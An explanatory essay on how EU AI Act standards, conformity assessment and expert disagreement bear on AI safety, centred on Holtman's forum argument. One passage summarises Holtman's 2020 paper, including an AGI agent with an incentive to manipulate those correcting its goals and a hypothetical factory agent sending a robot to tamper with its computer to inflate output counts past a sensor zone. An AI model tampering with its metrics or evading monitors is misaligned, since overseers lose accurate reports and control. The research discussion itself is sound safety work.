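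EN 18286 also requires the company to decide how far to rely on harmonised standards for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Until those standards are available, the company can either write its own justification for each requirement or wait for them.

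## How far does Holtman think standards can deal with AI risk?

A provider may have no standard to follow because JTC 21 is late or because its experts could not agree on how to show that a system is safe. Holtman has argued that unsafe systems can be kept off the market even when the experts disagree about this.

The argument comes from a forum exchange that began on 26 May 2023, when Karnofsky's *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards* (2023) offered at least $75 an hour for studies of how standards work in other industries. One commenter replied that nobody really knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful AI system is safe, and that many experts disagree about what evidence would be enough.

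Holtman answered, in the discussion under *Seeking Paid Case Studies on Standards*, that "Deciding not to agree is always an option." The reasoning goes like this:

1. A safety standard defines a level of safety and ways to verify that a system reaches it.
2. If the experts cannot agree on an evidence-based method for some system, the standard offers that system no route to compliance. Usually it does so implicitly.
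3. If the law requires compliance with the standard before sale, the provider can never sell the system in the EU.
4. For an online system, this means never letting it interact with people in the EU.

Holtman added that "radioactively unpredictable" systems are the easiest cases, because experts soon agree that no method could verify them. The harder cases are systems that might be safe enough. Holtman wrote that deciding about those is complicated in nearly every field, with or without standards.

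A partial precedent is IEC 61508-3, an international standard for software with safety functions, which recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems because engineers cannot easily verify its parts. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) mentions this recommendation and reports that the international standards bodies have announced work on a specification for using AI in safety functions. So a committee that recommends against a technology may later look for a way to accept it.

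### Bridges, car factories and safety cultures

In the comment, Holtman refers readers to "section 14 of this paper" for more on deciding when something is safe enough. The paper is almost certainly Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), whose section 14 deals with that question. Section 14 of Holtman's other long paper on AGI, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), contains only the conclusions.

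Earlier in the 2020 paper, Holtman proves that a safety layer reduces an AGI agent's incentive to manipulate the people who correct its goals. But the proof holds only inside a mathematical model, and a real machine may behave differently.

Bridge designers have a similar problem. They simulate a bridge under many plausible conditions and check that the force on each steel part stays below the strength of the steel divided by a safety factor. With a factor of 3, for example, a beam that would fail at 300 tonnes may carry at most 100.

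The 3 has to cover several kinds of uncertainty. The steelmaker has good figures on how much its steel varies. Past records give some information about storms and traffic, but less about future extremes. Wind and traffic can also make a bridge swing in ways that are hard to predict by calculation or simulation. The choice of 3 therefore rests partly on judgement.

Engineers make such choices within what Holtman calls a *safety culture*, a set of written and unwritten rules, based on consensus, for making safety decisions when science gives no clear answer. The rules cover which tests to run and where gut feeling is allowed. They also reflect a society's values. Car safety engineers, for example, accept more deaths per kilometre than aircraft designers do. Holtman notes that in some safety cultures, limiting liability matters more than keeping everyone safe.

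The paper applies this to an imaginary car factory run by an AGI agent. The agent might send a robot to tamper with its computer and inflate the count of cars built. Holtman therefore puts the computer in a separate building, with a safety zone of five metres of mostly empty space on every side. Sensors mounted on the computer monitor this zone, and the agent gets a penalty whenever something enters it. Two things could still go wrong:

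- The agent wrongly predicts that the sensors will miss a robot painted with pink polka dots, and sends it in. Engineers can study this kind of error in simulations and adjust the size of the zone.
- The agent speeds up the production line without foreseeing that the change will blow up the factory 20 minutes later. This risk is harder to estimate because, like the swinging of a bridge, it involves complex feedback.

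An agent that works directly with people would be even harder to assess, because people learn and react to it. Holtman thought it unlikely that research would ever make all these risks fully tractable. Holtman also thought that existing industries would extend their own rules to cover AGI, rather than share a single safety culture for it.

A standards committee is one place where members of a safety culture write down its rules, which complicates the forum argument. When experts lack decisive evidence about a system, they can refuse it, or they can agree on a safety factor or a procedure and approve it. Holtman says a safety culture exists to help practitioners either ship a design or abandon it while some uncertainty remains.

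### Selling a system without a standard

The AI Act's standards are voluntary, but the third step of the forum argument assumes that the law makes the standard compulsory. Holtman conceded in the same comment that a provider who cannot comply with the standards would have "several other options", but did not say what they were. Holtman added that none would be a loophole for evading all expert scrutiny.

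Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a provider without a standard loses only the presumption of conformity. It can still sell a system that meets the Act's requirements in another way.

Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications, which bring the same presumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, the Commission can do this only if the standards organisations have refused its request, missed the deadline, not addressed fundamental rights well enough or delivered work that doesn't match the request. There must also be no cited standard covering the requirement, and none expected within a reasonable period. A provider that doesn't follow the specifications must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

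This weakens Holtman's argument, because if experts decline to agree, the decision may just pass to the Commission. JTC 21 has already missed its deadline, so whether the Commission is now allowed to step in depends largely on what counts as a reasonable period.

Article 42 offers shortcuts for particular requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a cybersecurity shortcut for systems that already meet the relevant requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

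Under Article 43, biometric systems are currently the only ones listed in Annex III that can need a check by an outside assessor, called a notified body, before sale. Our CV company can therefore check its own software and declare that it complies, although a market surveillance authority may examine it later. Holtman's assurance about expert scrutiny seems too strong for systems like this one.

It holds up better for some physical products. Suppose a manufacturer makes a ride-on toy car with an AI system that brakes for obstacles, and the safety law for the toy lets the manufacturer do its own assessment if it has applied harmonised standards throughout. Suppose also that JTC 21 has finished its other standards, but its experts cannot agree on how to test whether such a braking system is robust.

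Under the amended Article 43, the manufacturer may assess the toy itself only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those available do not cover robustness, so the manufacturer has to go to a notified body. The AI component alone would not have required this. The notified body's engineers then examine the manufacturer's own evidence about the brakes. If they are convinced, the toy can go on sale.

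So the disagreement in JTC 21 costs the manufacturer time and fees, and gives outside experts a say. It does not ban the toy.

### When does disagreement block a product?

According to the guide by Pouget and colleagues, which Holtman helped update in 2025, disagreement may instead lead the working group to drop the controversial material. In the guide, missing material only makes the standard less complete, whereas on the forum Holtman took a missing method to mean that a system has no way to comply.

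The outcome depends on what the committee leaves in the standard. If the standard still requires proof that the toy brakes reliably, but no accepted test works for this kind of AI, the manufacturer cannot comply with it. If the committee deletes the whole requirement, the manufacturer can comply with what remains, but gets no presumption of conformity on braking.

In either case the manufacturer still has to satisfy the Act, and its product is blocked only if it cannot make a convincing case of its own. The experts' disagreement could weaken that case, because Article 8(1) requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. A test that half the committee rejected is hard to describe as generally acknowledged. This is probably the best way to defend Holtman's argument under the current Act.

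But the lack of an agreed test is also a problem for the authorities. A regulator who wants to take our CV company's software off the market has no accepted measure of bias by which to judge it, and the company can cite experts who would have accepted its method.

Disagreement also seems more likely to leave a gap in a standard than to block it. Companies that want to sell a system have a reason to prefer deleting a requirement to facing a test they would fail, and a committee that is behind schedule has a reason to give in. In a comment on a forum post about standards, Krier thought consensus might be difficult where the parties have different incentives. Krier suggested imagining a negotiation with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts that AI poses an existential risk, and asking where the two sides would disagree.

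Holtman's argument works best for systems that nearly everyone on the committee considers unsafe. Where experts disagree, the argument depends on the committee keeping a demanding requirement that some members want to remove.

### Acceptable risk and lead in food

Pouget and colleagues use Articles 8(1) and 9 to show what a standard could add to the law. Under these articles the residual risk must be acceptable in light of the state of the art, but the Act does not say to whom. According to the guide, a standard could:

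- say whose view of acceptability counts
- explain how to make the judgement, for example with a team of experts on the application, on society's expectations and on AI
- say when to consult the people affected, and how
- describe suitable ways to estimate the remaining risk
- list the risks that a competent practitioner should know about

Food safety experts can often go further and set a numerical limit. They might decide that the risk of lead poisoning from a food is acceptable if a representative sample contains less than a given number of parts per million of lead. A food company without toxicologists can then send a sample to a laboratory and compare the result with the limit.

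Pouget and colleagues think the AI Act's experts are unlikely to produce similar limits, because AI systems are too diverse and there is no long experience with them, as there is with food. They expect the standards to describe processes that need expert judgement to work properly.

For our CV company, this means finding people who understand recruitment, discrimination and machine learning, and asking them whether the remaining bias is acceptable. Another company's team might look at the same figures and disagree. The draft standard prEN 18228 leaves even the criteria for this judgement to the provider.

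Few systems would have no route to compliance under a standard like this, because a company can nearly always assemble a team, follow the process and record a favourable judgement. Much then depends on whether a regulator challenges that judgement. This approach is very different from the refusal that Holtman described on the forum. It is similar to section 14 of the 2020 paper, where engineers also use judgement to settle what they cannot calculate. Holtman is only one of three authors, so the guide is weak evidence that his own view changed.

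### Missing thresholds and tests

Pouget and the software quality consultant Zuhdi wanted more precision than the guide expects. They found that existing standards require companies to set criteria for acceptable risk but give little help with setting them. Setting them is especially difficult for fundamental rights. The EU's Charter lists fifty of these rights, and courts usually decide how serious a violation is.

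People who write standards are reluctant to set such thresholds because they feel they lack the expertise and authority. Consumer and digital rights groups agree that these decisions belong in the democratic process. Pouget and Zuhdi therefore suggested that the Commission issue guidelines or common specifications. The Commission might decide, for example, that a consistent 20 percent disparity in job evaluation scores between protected groups requires further investigation. If our CV company's software gave men an average of 60 points and equally qualified women 48, the company would have to find out why.

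A number like this would be easy for a regulator to check. It would also be somewhat arbitrary, and a company might stop working on the problem at 19 percent.

Pouget and Zuhdi also found that tests were missing. The Commission's specifications for HIV and coronavirus tests state how many experiments to run, who should run them, what to measure and what results are good enough. AI standards were far less exact. In a Joint Research Centre study of eight promising ones, all scored middling or poor on maturity and detail. Pouget and Zuhdi attributed this partly to the technology. Engineers can check conventional software piece by piece, but most machine learning systems are more like the human body, and people have to learn about them through extensive testing. If precise standards proved too hard to write, Pouget and Zuhdi wanted the EU to invest in skilled regulators and assessors instead.

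In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that a general AI standard cannot set thresholds for every sector. A share of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose general standards for methods and evidence, and further standards in which each sector sets its own limits.

The Digital Omnibus may lead to part of this second layer. It obliges the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product laws together. That could help the toy manufacturer, but not our CV company, whose software is not covered by those product laws.

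Bisconti and Galisai suggest a staged release when nobody knows the right threshold. The provider gives the system to a few users, monitors it closely and expands access if nothing goes wrong. Holtman's fallback would keep the same system off the market until experts agreed on a method. A staged release seems reasonable for software that ranks CVs, because a few employers could compare its rankings with those of their recruiters and reconsider rejected applicants. It offers much less protection if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

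### Can anyone verify compliance?

Even a complete standard is of limited use if two competent assessors reach different conclusions with it. Bisconti and Galisai explain that AI makes this likely, because the same model can give different outputs for the same input. They would therefore have a second laboratory check that measured properties, such as the error rate, stay stable when conditions vary within set limits. The laboratory should also report how much these properties varied, but it would not have to reproduce every output.

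In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the law into a list of checks. They sorted the Act's obligations into eleven requirements and matched each with checks, which are either *controls* that examine procedures and safeguards or *tests* that measure how a system behaves. Five of the seven checks for robustness are tests, including simulated attacks, while all seven for human oversight are controls.

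An assessor using this list could confirm that recruiters can override our CV company's ranking, but would not measure how often they notice a bad ranking. Buscemi and colleagues do not present their list as exhaustive, and they allow for other ways of breaking down the law, so assessors could still differ.

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to assess software that recognises emotions from faces. They found the catalogue valuable for structured evaluation, but it is not a harmonised standard and cannot replace the legal procedure.

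### The leading developers

Most of this work concerns ordinary high-risk systems. The commenter whom Holtman answered worried about very powerful ones, and standards may have less effect on the companies that build them. In another forum discussion, a researcher who had written an early report on AI standards argued that they mainly spread good practice from the leading developers to everyone else, which raises the minimum level of safety but seldom changes what the leaders do. A commenter on *How Technical Safety Standards Could Promote TAI Safety*, a post about transformative AI, suspected that a safe developer would have to go beyond any standard.

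Holtman's argument offers a partial answer, since a legal barrier to the EU market would apply to a leading developer as much as to a small one. But JTC 21's standards would apply to a leading developer only when it sells a high-risk system. The Code of Practice covers its general-purpose models instead. The standards are also bound to lag behind the newest safety research, because the Commission's definition of the state of the art excludes experimental methods.

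A safety team may also find on its own that it cannot justify a release. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a scenario where a robot company wants to deploy a coding agent, an AI system that writes software. The researchers could not justify deploying it as first proposed. They widened the definition of the system to include the development process and the robots around the agent, which let them add more safeguards. They also replaced the decision to deploy with a less critical one, to invest in further controls and gather evidence for a later decision.
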